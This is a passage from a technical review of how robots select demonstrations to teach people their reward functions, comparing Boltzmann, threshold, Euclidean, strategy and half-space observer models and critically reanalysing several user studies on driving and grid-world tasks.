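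*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) reports that Ho and colleagues chose the follow-up's parameters to give the best qualitative match to human demonstrations. This is a reasonable way to show that a model reproduces a pattern, but it doesn't measure how strongly observers respond to evidence.

The β in the maze model of Baker and colleagues is closer to what a robot's designer needs, because they compared the model with observers' ratings. A value from that model would still describe how people infer a destination, in the units of a particular maze. It could suggest roughly how cautious or sharp people's inferences are, but a designer could not simply reuse it in a model of how people infer a car's priorities.

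### The noise of a human demonstrator

When robots learn from people, engineers often estimate how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour. This parameter, commonly called β, is easy to confuse with the observer's λ because it enters the same exponential formula. But a person who drives badly can still judge someone else's driving well. In the teaching problem, the robot demonstrator makes no mistakes, but the λ of the person watching it can still be low.

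In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. They point out that the Boltzmann formula describes an inability to pick the best option rather than a process of learning, so their model keeps β fixed and lets the person's estimate of the rewards improve over time.

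A demonstrator's noise can provably help an onlooker learn. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula and their estimates converge on the truth, the onlooker can eventually infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it. If we know only that the demonstrator's average loss shrinks to zero, the onlooker can learn which option is best but has no guarantee of learning the values of the others. The same limit applies when the demonstrator is a robot that always acts optimally.

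The method for recovering values from frequencies also takes β as known. The scale problem applies here too, since doubling β and halving all the rewards would produce the same behaviour.

Even a good estimate of β may not be the best value for drawing inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring their rewards. Their example has two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the second does. But if each model works backwards from the behaviours to the rewards, the first gives a probability of 1/8 to the correct set of nine rewards, and the second gives 4/27, which is slightly higher. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second model, but its own data give 4/27.)

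The example is somewhat artificial, because both models assume that the two rewards are equally common, although one accounts for six of the nine observations. If the models assumed the right proportions, the one that predicts better would also infer the reward better. But models of people are usually wrong in some respect, so it is safer to fit λ to the judgements that the robot is meant to influence.

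### Differences between people

A single λ can mislead even when it fits the average well. Suppose half of an audience has λ = 0.2 and half has λ = 5, and everyone starts with even odds between θ* and one rival. After an example with a gap of 1, the average belief in θ* is 0.77, the same as for one observer with λ = 1.2. After a gap of 4, that observer would reach 0.99, but the audience's average would be only 0.85 because the half with λ = 0.2 would still be unsure.

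Milli and Dragan found large differences between individuals when they reanalysed the coloured-tile data. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people in the showing condition better than the ordinary planner did. An even mixture of the two models fit the whole group best. In simulations with that mixture, a robot that assumed people were teaching inferred the right reward 97% of the time. When the simulated people varied as much as the real ones, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%.

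One solution is for the robot to estimate how each person learns while teaching them. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes a robot that keeps a probability for each way a person might learn. After every example, it compares the person's actual belief with the belief predicted by each learning strategy, and gives more probability to the strategies that predicted well. It then uses the updated probabilities to pick the next example.

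In one simulation, a robot arm reached for either a cup or a plate. Some simulated people learned best from direct movements and others from exaggerated ones. At first, the robot chose a slightly exaggerated movement, which taught both groups reasonably well. After about five steps, it taught as well as a robot that was given each person's strategy from the start, even when its initial estimate of the mix of people was wrong.

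The same method could estimate λ by treating each possible value as a strategy. The robot could show an example with a moderate gap early on, mainly to find out how cautious the person is. Losey and O'Malley propose a similar trade-off, in which the robot gives extra weight to actions that reveal how the person learns. However, their simulated people reported their exact beliefs after every step. A passenger would answer a few questions at most, so the robot would have very little data to distinguish a low λ from a careless answer.

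The robot in Mirenzi and Admoni's study relies on an assumed update rule. Between lessons, it shows its human teacher a pair of table arrangements to convey what it has learned. It picks the pair that would best correct the teacher's picture of its knowledge, assuming that the teacher fully absorbs each pair. Among 101 participants, these pairs improved what the robot finally learned, compared with no information and with a simple summary of its beliefs. But the effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences, respectively. They could have been small because people absorbed the pairs only partly, though the study didn't test that explanation.

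## Other ways to make the observer's update cautious

The Boltzmann observer assumes that people compare the total reward of the shown trajectory with the best total available under each candidate reward function, and that they lower the candidate's probability exponentially as the difference grows. Huang and colleagues varied these two assumptions separately. They replaced the reward gap with a general distance, d, between the shown trajectory and the best trajectory under a candidate, then tried three distances and two rules for updating the candidate's probability based on d.

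### Dropping a candidate only past a threshold

Under the threshold rule, the observer drops a candidate only if the distance exceeds a fixed tolerance, τ:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The exact-inference observer is the special case where d is the reward gap and τ is zero. A positive τ models a person who can't tell a slightly worse trajectory from the best one but still sorts candidates into possible and impossible. This demands less of a person than the exponential rule does, because they only have to remember which candidates are left.

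Weak evidence never adds up under this rule. Suppose the delivery robot takes a two-step detour around mud, and one candidate penalizes mud as much as 1.9 steps, which gives a gap of 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the observer keeps that candidate no matter how many such detours the robot shows. A Boltzmann observer with λ = 1 would cut the candidate's weight to 0.05 after 30 detours. The threshold rule may be more realistic for repeated demonstrations, since watching the same clip again changes nothing.

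Strong evidence also counts no more than evidence that barely passes the threshold. In an earlier comparison, example A had gaps of 10 and 0.5 against two wrong candidates, and example B had a gap of 3 against both. The two examples tie if τ is below 0.5, B teaches more if τ is between 0.5 and 3, and A teaches more if τ is between 3 and 10. A therefore suits the more cautious person, as it does with the Boltzmann observer.

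Because of such ties, the robot may pick an example from which a slightly more tolerant person would learn nothing. If τ is 3, for instance, a distance of 3.1 counts the same as a distance of 300. In Huang's simulations, observers with twice the assumed τ learned almost nothing from any list. A designer could reduce the risk by breaking ties in favour of the larger distance. Huang chose τ with the same rule of thumb as for λ.

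### Comparing paths instead of rewards

A passenger sees where a car goes, not what reward it collects. The Euclidean distance therefore compares positions:

d = (1/T) · Σ ‖s′ₜ − sₜ‖.

Here T is the number of time steps, sₜ is the robot's position at step t, and s′ₜ is its position at that step on the best trajectory under the candidate. The result is the average distance between the real car and an imaginary car following that best trajectory. This measure models people who cannot distinguish paths that look alike. Huang chose it because psychologists have found that straight-line distance roughly matches how people judge similarity when they perceive several dimensions together, as they do with an object's location.

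This measure avoids the problem of reward scale. Doubling a candidate's weights leaves its Euclidean distance unchanged, because its best path stays the same. A candidate with very large weights therefore can't dominate the choice of examples, and a designer can treat 1/λ as a distance in metres. The greedy guarantee for the unnormalised Boltzmann observer still holds, because the distance is never negative and is zero for θ*.

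But the measure ignores how far a candidate's best path outscores the alternatives. For candidates with mud costs of 0, 1 and 1.9, the delivery robot's best path goes straight through the mud, so a two-step detour counts equally against all three. If a candidate gives equal scores to passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, its distance depends on which path the planning program returns.

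Averaging over time can also hide what a passenger would notice most. Suppose that for one second of a ten-second clip, the car drives a metre closer to its neighbour than it would under some candidate. The average distance between the two trajectories is 10 centimetres, the same as for a constant 10-centimetre shift that nobody would see. The formula also needs trajectories of equal length, as in the driving study. When the lengths differ, Huang suggests first stretching or compressing one trajectory in time to match the other.

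### Treating similar manoeuvres as the same

The strategy distance is even coarser. It is zero if two trajectories follow the same strategy and infinite otherwise. It models someone who notices that the car merged in front of another car but not how closely it merged.

Huang and colleagues sorted their driving environments into four classes, with two strategies in each. When another car is in the robot's target lane, the robot can merge in front of it or behind it. When a car is ahead, the robot can follow or pass, and when a car is tailgating, it can speed up or change lanes. In the fourth class, the robot doesn't interact with the other car and either merges or drives straight on.

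With this distance, the threshold rule and the exponential rule are identical. An infinite distance reduces the candidate's weight to zero under both rules, because it exceeds any τ and exp(−λ · ∞) is zero for any positive λ. A distance of zero leaves the weight unchanged under both. Two rules and three distances therefore give five distinct models instead of six, and the strategy model has no parameter to set.

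The table shows how much weight each model leaves on four candidate mud costs after the two-step detour. It uses λ = 1, τ = 0.5, and an assumed average distance of one square between the detour and the straight route.

| Candidate mud cost | Reward gap | Exponential, reward | Threshold, reward | Exponential, Euclidean | Threshold, Euclidean | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
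| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models differ most on a mud cost of 1.9. The reward-based observers barely doubt it, because at that cost the detour would be only slightly worse than the best route. The others reject it as firmly as they reject free mud, because both predict the same wrong route. If the main goal is for people to predict where the robot will go, the second treatment has some appeal, but a person who found the two routes nearly equal in value would probably not reject a cost of 1.9 so firmly.

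The strategy observer is therefore cautious about small differences in driving but not about close decisions. They can't tell apart candidates that always lead to the same strategies, such as one that leads the car to merge just behind another and one that leads it to leave a wide space, though a passenger might find these very different. Someone also has to define the strategies. Huang used hand-picked rules, but suggests that a program could group trajectories by their feature totals, or group two paths together if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle.

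### How each list taught the other observers

A robot will never know exactly which model fits its audience, so it matters whether examples chosen for one observer also teach another. Huang tested this in simulation with seven lists of examples: one for each of the five models, one for the exact-inference observer and one from random environments. Six simulated observers, the five approximate ones and the exact one, each saw every list, and Huang recorded their final belief in θ*. (The 2017 paper describes the same test with eight lists and seven observers, because it counts the strategy model twice.)

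As expected, each observer learned best from the list designed for it. The two lists based on Euclidean distance, one for each rule, worked best across observers they weren't designed for. The random list taught only the exact-inference observer.

Huang doesn't explain why the Euclidean lists did well. Plausibly, two cars that spend most of a clip far apart have usually chosen different strategies and accumulated different feature totals, so the example is also evidence for observers who compare strategies or rewards. A small reward gap or a change of strategy predicts the other measures less reliably.

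The settings may also have contributed, because the Euclidean observers may have been more cautious than the others. A list that convinces a very cautious observer tends to convince less cautious ones too, whatever distance they use. The test used only one θ*, so a car with a different θ* might have produced a different ranking.

When Huang's simulated observers overlooked acceleration or turning, the list of examples designed for a given type of observer was no longer always the best one for that type. The list for the threshold observer with Euclidean distance was slightly more robust than the others, especially when observers ignored acceleration. This is some reason to prefer it if people will watch the examples on video.

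### Half-spaces with a soft edge

Lee and colleagues, whose robot tests people between demonstrations, soften exact inference in a different way. They scale every candidate weight vector to length 1, so in their grid worlds, which have three features, each candidate is a point on the surface of a sphere.

Their model compares the shown trajectory ξ with a counterfactual ξ′, a trajectory that the person might have expected instead. Let Δ be the difference in feature totals, μ(ξ) − μ(ξ′). The shown trajectory is at least as good as the counterfactual under θ if

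θ·Δ ≥ 0.

The weight vectors that satisfy this form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of the sphere. For the delivery robot, the two-step detour crosses one less patch of mud than the straight route and takes two more steps, so Δ is (−1, 2) and the condition is that a patch of mud is at least as bad as two steps.

In the earlier model from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals*, the observer discards everything on the wrong side of the boundary. Lee and colleagues instead give each candidate a weight of

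1 on the consistent side, and exp(−κ · sin α) on the other side,

where α is the angle between the candidate and the boundary. All candidates on the consistent side are equally acceptable, and the weight falls off smoothly on the other side. The falling part comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a version of the bell curve for the surface of a sphere. The concentration, κ, plays a role like that of λ. At κ = 0 the observer learns nothing, and as κ grows without limit the observer discards the whole inconsistent side.

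Lee's thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), describes the model in more detail and sets κ to 2 because this seemed to give the right balance of signal and noise. This was a practical choice, like Huang's λ.

If we ignore the feature for recharging stations, the detour gives weights of 0.17, 0.53, 0.96 and 1 to mud costs of 0, 1, 1.9 and 3. No candidate can be more than 90 degrees past the boundary, so the lowest possible weight is e⁻², or about 0.14. One constraint can therefore shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most 7.4, whereas the reward-gap rule has no such limit. A single demonstration can shift the odds further, because the robot may compare it with several counterfactuals and apply a constraint for each.

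### Why large gaps lose their advantage

The two exponential rules are closely related. Take a candidate on the wrong side of the boundary, and suppose that the counterfactual is its best trajectory. Its reward gap is −θ·Δ. Because θ has length 1, this equals |Δ| · sin α, where |Δ| is the length of the feature difference. The weights are then

- reward-gap rule: exp(−λ · |Δ| · sin α)
- half-space rule: exp(−κ · sin α).

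The half-space observer therefore behaves like a Boltzmann observer with λ = κ/|Δ|. They become more cautious in exact proportion to the size of the difference they are shown, so only the direction of that difference affects their update.

Suppose the straight route crosses four patches of mud and the detour takes eight extra steps. Every feature difference is then four times as large, but the boundary is still at a mud cost of 2. With λ = 0.89, both rules assign a weight of 0.53 to a mud cost of 1 in the small scene. In the large scene, the half-space rule still assigns 0.53, but the reward-gap rule assigns 0.08.

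A robot that assumes the half-space rule has no reason to prefer the large scene for its size, but it might still choose a large scene to place the boundary more precisely. Taking a ten-step detour around four patches of mud shows that the penalty for each patch is at least 2.5. This counts against candidates between 2 and 2.5, which the two-step detour does not.

Mirenzi and Admoni use the same geometry but reverse the roles, so a person teaches a robot by ranking pairs of trajectories. They divide each feature difference by its length. In their mathematical analysis, which assumes a hard boundary, a pair that removes half of the learner's belief is worth one bit of information and a pair that removes three quarters is worth two, regardless of the size of the difference between the trajectories.

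Ignoring the size of a difference would suit people who judge differences in proportion to the scene, but it also gives full weight to differences too small to see. If two cars' paths differ by a few centimetres, the half-space rule changes the observer's belief as much as it would for a dramatic merge with the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid this error. It matters less in a grid world, where the smallest difference is a whole step, than on a road.

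### Replacing candidates as the belief narrows

Lee and colleagues store the belief in a particle filter, which is a set of weighted candidates, or particles. Huang and colleagues also use weighted candidates, but keep the same set throughout the lesson. With five reward features, 1,000 candidates provide only about four values for each feature's reward weight. As evidence accumulates, a few candidates may end up with nearly all the probability, and the model can't represent rewards that fall between them. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* criticises the fixed set because the result depends on the initial draw and the belief may approach the true reward more slowly.

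The particle filter tracks how many particles still matter with the effective sample size,

1 / Σ w²,

where the weights w add up to 1. A thousand equal weights give 1,000, but if ten particles share all the weight equally, the result is 10. When the number falls too low, the filter draws a new set, copying particles in proportion to their weights and adding a little random noise so that the copies differ. It also adjusts the number of particles to the complexity of the belief. This concentrates the candidates where the person's belief probably lies.

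The disadvantage is extra planning, since new candidates need new best trajectories. To keep up with a live lesson, Lee computed the best behaviour for 2,500 points on the sphere beforehand and matched each particle to the nearest point. The particles can move freely, but their predicted behaviour still comes from a fixed list. That works with three features, but covering five as densely would take far more points.

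The robot chooses its next demonstration by comparing the possible ones with what a person would expect based on 25 particles spread widely over the current belief.

### Learning from test answers

In Huang's model, the probabilities are one person's degrees of belief in the candidate rewards. In the particle filter, each particle is a reward that the person might have in mind, so the spread of the particles also reflects the robot's uncertainty about the person. The filter uses the same update for demonstrations and test answers, even though demonstrations change the person's beliefs and test answers reveal them.

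Suppose the person has watched the two-step detour and, when asked to predict the robot's route in a similar scene, wrongly says it will cross the mud. The robot compares this answer with the correct one and gets a new constraint, that the person thinks the penalty for mud is at most two steps. A model with hard boundaries could satisfy both this constraint and the one from the detour only with a penalty of exactly 2, whereas the particle filter can combine them without eliminating anything.

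The combination is slow, though, to respond to evidence that the person didn't learn the lesson. If the person starts with four equally likely mud costs, 0, 1, 3 and 6, the filter gives a probability of 0.26 to the two costs below 2 after the demonstration. This rises only to 0.35 after the wrong answer, and it takes three such answers to pass one half. The candidates nearest the boundary lose the least weight, which would suit a person who had settled on a compromise, but the person may have missed the point of the demonstration.

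Lee's thesis adds a reset for answers that conflict strongly with the current belief. If the total weight of the particles before rescaling falls below a threshold, the filter adds new particles, most of them consistent with the answer. The idea comes from robot navigation, where a robot must work out its position again after someone picks it up and moves it.

Narayan's thesis, dated May 2025 and posted online in August 2026, reuses this particle filter to choose demonstrations and tests. But every participant saw the same sequence, so participants were corrected after a wrong answer, but the answer did not change which demonstrations came next.

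## What happened when people were shown the chosen examples

Huang and colleagues tested the observer models by showing people the examples each model had selected, then checking how well those people could recognise the car's driving in new situations. If a model describes people well, its examples should teach them more.

### The driving test

Participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other car. The simulated car's reward function had five weighted features, and the weights did not make the car especially cautious about keeping away from others. The selection program compared 1,000 candidate rewards across 21,216 environments. The car had to merge near the other car in 3,536 of these, the other car was ahead in 1,768 and behind in another 1,768, and the cars did not interact in the remaining 14,144.

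The study ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had six groups that each saw a different list of examples. One list came from the exact-inference observer. The other five came from the approximate observers, which use either the exponential rule or a threshold and compare trajectories by reward gap, Euclidean distance or strategy. Of the 191 people who took part, 30 could not name the car's two possible goals at the end of the study. Excluding them left 161, or about 27 per group.

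Huang and colleagues showed each participant six new scenes with four possible trajectories in each. Participants picked the trajectory that best matched the car's style and rated their confidence in each of the four from 1 to 7. The researchers couldn't ask people to write down the car's weights, or to drive as the car would, since people find it hard to drive like anyone but themselves. Each scene called for a different one of the six manoeuvres that involve the other car, such as merging in front or merging behind. In each scene, two trajectories used the right manoeuvre and two used its opposite.

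A participant's score for a scene was their confidence in the trajectory they chose, positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. Someone who guesses at random with a confidence of 4 averages −2. Someone who always knows the manoeuvre but guesses between its two versions is right half the time and averages zero.

A drawback of the score is that a list could do better by making people less sure of themselves, without helping them to be right more often. If a person is right with probability p and has confidence c, the expected score is c(2p − 1), so lower confidence gives a higher score when p is below one half.

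### Which lists taught best

The table gives the main comparisons between groups. The last three come from later rounds of the study. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the lists taught equally well. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Reward gap, Euclidean distance and strategy | .07 |
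| Best list against exact-inference list | .025 |
| Best list against random list | .23 |
| Best list with missing manoeuvres added, against random list | .049 |
| Random list covering every manoeuvre, against random list | .159 |

Lists based on Euclidean distance did best and lists based on the reward gap did worst, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lists for exponential observers did very slightly worse than lists for threshold observers, mostly when the distance was Euclidean, but this was not significant either. The Boltzmann observer with a reward gap therefore combined the least successful distance with the slightly less successful rule.

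Huang and colleagues suggest an explanation for each result. People may keep a candidate in mind because its best path looks like the one they saw, regardless of the rewards. They may also find it easier to remember which candidates are still possible than to keep track of a probability for each. The study did not test either explanation.

The published test comparing distances has 163 degrees of freedom for error. That number should be smaller than the number of people analysed, but only 161 people remained in the whole study. The analysis may have counted the strategy group twice, since its list belongs to both update rules. If so, the evidence for a difference is slightly weaker than the p-value suggests.

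The threshold observer with Euclidean distance produced the best list, the only one that Huang and colleagues tested formally against the exact-inference list. It did significantly better, which they took as support for their central claim that a robot should allow for inexact inference. But choosing the best of five lists before testing it makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which raises it to .125, above the usual .05 threshold. Most of the other approximate lists did little better than the exact-inference list, which consisted of a single clip.

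Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of examples in a list and people's scores (r = 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

The researchers then tested whether chosen examples worked better than random ones. They recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random environments, as many as in the longest of the other lists. On average, more than five of eight random environments involve no interaction. Even so, the best list did not do significantly better than the random one, and the exact-inference list appeared to do worse.

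To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky random list, the researchers drew 1,000 of them, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact-inference observer, and used the one in the middle. This safeguard was probably limited, because the exact-inference observer learned perfectly from the random list in the simulations. If this was the same list, every list ranked above it also had a perfect score, so the researchers could not have told from the ranking which of them would teach people well.

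### Seeing one manoeuvre but not its opposite

Huang and colleagues noticed in the answers that people did well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had watched the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to think it would always merge in front.

The researchers counted the helpful examples for each test. For a test on merging behind, the count is the number of times the list shows the car merging behind. If it never does, the count is minus the number of times the car merges in front. A list with three merges in front and none behind would have a count of 3 for a test on merging in front and −3 for a test on merging behind. The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83.

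That relation is very strong, but it is between averages. The published figures fit 42 data points, one for each of seven lists on each of six tests. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the count would predict a single person's answers much less accurately. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after seeing the data. And because the test gave equal weight to all six manoeuvres, any list that left one out was bound to score lower.

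They concluded that inferring a reward does not fully explain how people generalise from examples. However, an observer who reasons only about rewards can make the same mistake. Suppose an observer with λ = 1 thinks the delivery robot's penalty for mud is equally likely to be 0, 1, 3 or 6. The observer gives a probability of 0.75 to the correct answer, that the robot would cross the mud rather than take a four-step detour. After watching the robot take a two-step detour, the observer lowers this to 0.60, because the detour makes a penalty of 6 more likely. If the observer also sees the robot cross the mud, the probability rises to 0.92.

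A stronger objection is that, under the models, every list was complete before it reached the ten-example limit, even when people would still have benefited from seeing another manoeuvre.

### Adding the missing manoeuvres

Huang and colleagues changed the selection rule so that the list would cover every manoeuvre. The robot now maximises

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν · (number of different strategies shown),

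where the strategies are the six manoeuvres plus the two ways of driving without interaction. The weight ν is zero as long as new examples noticeably raise the belief in θ*, and then switches to 1. From that point, a new strategy adds a full point, which is more than any gain in belief could add. The program therefore fills in the missing strategies, using the observer model to pick the best example of each.

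The researchers applied this to their best list. For comparison, they made a random list with one environment from each of the eight strategy classes. They recruited 63 people for these two lists and kept 53. They then compared these people's scores with those of the people who had seen the original best and random lists.

The completed best list had the highest scores of the four, but its advantage over the random list was barely significant (p = .049), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Each group had only about 25 to 30 people, and they joined at different stages of the study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people across all four lists.

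For coverage across the four groups, both the paper and Huang's thesis report F(1, 107) = 1.82 with p = .07. This appears to be an error, because an F of 1.82 would give a p-value of about .18. A t-statistic of 1.82, from a closely related test, would give .07, so the authors may have printed t in place of F. If so, the p-value is right, but the result is still not statistically significant.

The random list with full coverage did not significantly beat the original random list. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the observer model was useful, since coverage succeeded only when combined with it. But one comparison can reach significance and another miss it even when the two lists teach about equally well. They do not report the relevant test, a direct comparison of the completed best list with the random list that had full coverage. The study therefore gives some support for showing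 every manoeuvre, but much less for using an observer model to choose the examples of each.

### Predicting people's answers

Huang later used the same data to test more directly whether the observer models could predict people's confidence ratings. Given a list of examples, each model produces a belief over candidate rewards, which determines a probability for every trajectory in a new scene. Huang compared these probabilities with the average ratings in each group.

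All five approximate models predicted the average ratings weakly, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40, which correspond to 12% to 16% of the variation. Although the Euclidean lists taught best, the correlations are so weak and similar that they give little reason to think people compare positions rather than rewards.

Huang also tried a model without rewards, based on psychologists' accounts of how people categorize things by comparing them with remembered cases. The modeled person recalls examples from the same type of environment, such as those that call for a merge, and expects the car to do something similar. A trajectory scores zero if the person hasn't seen the car use the same manoeuvre. Otherwise, it scores higher the closer it is to a remembered path. (The thesis prints the distance itself as the measure of similarity, which would give higher scores to less similar paths, but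 its text describes the reverse.) This model's correlation was 0.40, about the same as the others.

Combining the two kinds of reasoning gave the best predictions. The combined model gives each trajectory the smaller of two scores, one from inference and one from memory. It therefore predicts that someone will expect a trajectory only if it fits both the reward they have inferred and something they have seen the car do. This raised the correlations to between 0.40 and 0.61, depending on which inference model Huang used.

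The combined model also explains why seeing only the opposite manoeuvre is worse than seeing neither. If a person has watched the car merge in front but never behind, every trajectory that merges behind scores zero, however well it fits the inferred reward, so the person is drawn to the wrong answer when the correct one merges behind. If they have seen neither manoeuvre, all four options score zero and they have to guess, with at least some chance of being right.

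These results suggest that people use both inference and memory, but the support is modest. Huang built the memory model after finding the coverage effect and tested it on the same answers, which gave the model an advantage it would not have with new participants. Even the best correlation leaves more than 60% of the variation in the averages unexplained.

### Why the reward gap may have done badly

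The study cannot show whether people fail to compare rewards, because the reward-gap lists could have scored poorly for several other reasons.

The reward-gap model might have done better with a higher λ and no other change. Huang and colleagues chose one value of λ for each exponential model by a rule that used no data from people, and they never showed people lists made with other values. That rule tends to favour a low λ, and a robot that assumes a low λ can pick one-sided lists, with many examples of one behaviour and none of its opposite. Lists of this kind misled people in the study.

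The inverse temperature that best fits people's judgements can vary between tasks. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants watched an animation of an agent and, after each segment, picked the goals it was most likely to have. The researchers tried six inverse temperatures, from 0.125 to 4, and kept the one whose predictions best matched people's answers. It was 0.125 in one task and 2 in another. Because 0.125 was the lowest value they tried, an even lower one might have fitted better. Their parameter describes noise in the agent's actions rather than in the observer's judgement, but the result is still a reason not to rely on a single untested value.

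Huang suggests that participants, watching on video, may also have overlooked acceleration, one of the five features. The list that taught them best also worked best for Huang's simulated observers who ignored acceleration. If participants did overlook it, they could still have been comparing rewards, using the other four features.

People's scores measure how well the lists taught them, not how accurately the models behind the lists describe people. In the simulations, the Euclidean lists had also worked well for other kinds of observer. And because coverage was closely related to people's scores, the ranking of the distances could largely reflect which manoeuvres each list happened to include.

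### Whether people reason about rewards at all

All these observer models assume that people work out what the robot wants and then predict what it will do. Lage and colleagues tested this assumption with 147 people on two very different tasks. Their examples for reward-based learners came from an algorithm that assumes exact inference, so the study doesn't test the exponential rule.

In one task, a program treated simulated HIV patients by deciding whether to give each of two drugs, based on six measurements from blood tests. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. In the other task, an agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid where each tile's colour determined its reward. Participants studied examples, predicted nine new actions, and then described how they had made their predictions.

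In the HIV task, 78% of people described a form of imitation, in which they looked for a similar patient among the examples and copied the treatment. Only one person described reasoning about the program's goal. Guessing would have gotten 25% of the predictions right. People got 45% right with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with examples chosen for reward-based learners, a highly significant difference.

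In the grid, 27% of people described reasoning about rewards and 15% described imitation, while the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The type of examples made almost no difference, with 38% and 37% right. How people reasoned mattered much more. Those who described reasoning about rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, although these groups had only 20 and 11 people.

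Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate more in unfamiliar settings. They had also expected the HIV task to discourage reasoning about rewards because its dynamics are harder to understand. Knowing a program's reward function does not help someone predict its next action unless they can also work out what each action would lead to. Driving seems closer to the grid in this respect, since most people can picture what happens when a car brakes. But the two studies differ in too many ways to say how many of Huang and colleagues' participants reasoned about rewards.

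Comments from participants in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show a similar mixture. Two people independently sorted 47 comments about how participants had learned from a robot in small grid worlds. Their counts were 25 and 27 for reasoning about rewards, and 7 and 9 for imitation. The share of comments that resembled reasoning about rewards was 32% in the first study, where people saw two or three demonstrations per task, and 68% in the second, where they saw five. People may need several examples before they start to look for a reward. However, participants had learned from the tutorials that the robot earned and lost points for particular events, which may have encouraged them to think about rewards. Some also appeared to switch between approaches during the study.

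Narayan gathered fuller evidence by requiring 25 of 39 participants to explain their answers while they learned about the two robots, instead of inviting comments. Fifteen of the 25 reasoned mostly about rewards, including one who wrote of "testing my theory of green's value", and only two mostly imitated. The people who reasoned about rewards generally made the best predictions, both immediately and, among those who returned, a day or so later.

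This fits the results from Lage and colleagues' grid, but neither study shows that reasoning about rewards causes better predictions. People who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to reason that way, or better able to describe their reasoning. Narayan also did not test whether the differences between styles were significant, and a test would have meant little with only two imitators.

There is better evidence that modeling which rewards a person might still believe in can predict which tests they will find hard. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rates a test by how many of those rewards would lead to the correct answer; the fewer there are, the harder the test should be. Participants got 86% right on the tests rated easiest, 71% on the middle ones and 40% on the hardest, and they were less confident on harder tests. The model eliminates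 candidate rewards outright, so the result supports modeling a person's beliefs about the reward, but it doesn't support any particular way of lowering a candidate's probability gradually.

### Changing the lesson and not just the examples

Some of the clearest improvements came from changes that the reward-gap rule ignores. Under that rule, two demonstrations with the same gaps teach equally well, even if one looks more cluttered. In the second study in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, some participants saw demonstrations chosen to be visually simple and easy to compare, while others saw demonstrations chosen for the opposite qualities. On the hardest tests, the first group got 45% right and the second got 31%. There was no such difference on easier tests.

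Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching people about robots in two grid worlds. They recruited 206 people, kept 204, and divided them equally among the three methods. One group saw only a fixed series of demonstrations. Another also took tests along the way and saw the correct answer after a mistake. For the third group, the robot responded to a mistake with another demonstration and then kept testing the person until they answered correctly. The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

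The researchers measured how much less reward a person's predicted route would earn under θ* than the robot's best route. This shortfall is calculated in the same way as the reward gap, but for the person's predicted route. It averaged 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full method. The drop from 0.42 to 0.24, the 43% reduction mentioned earlier, was significant (p = .027). Most of the drop came from the harder of the two worlds, where the full method cut the shortfall from 0.62 to 0.33.

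The groups differed in how the robot taught, so this experiment can't show whether the robot's model of the observer was accurate. Lee and colleagues did not compare update rules within the full method, and the rule they used was not based on the size of the reward gap. A robot that keeps checking what people have learned may also not need as accurate a model, because it can correct some of the mistakes that the model failed to predict.

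In the harder world, people who received tests and corrections but no further help found the lesson less usable than those who only watched demonstrations, and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. The three groups rated their own understanding similarly, so a designer relying on those ratings would have missed the improvement.
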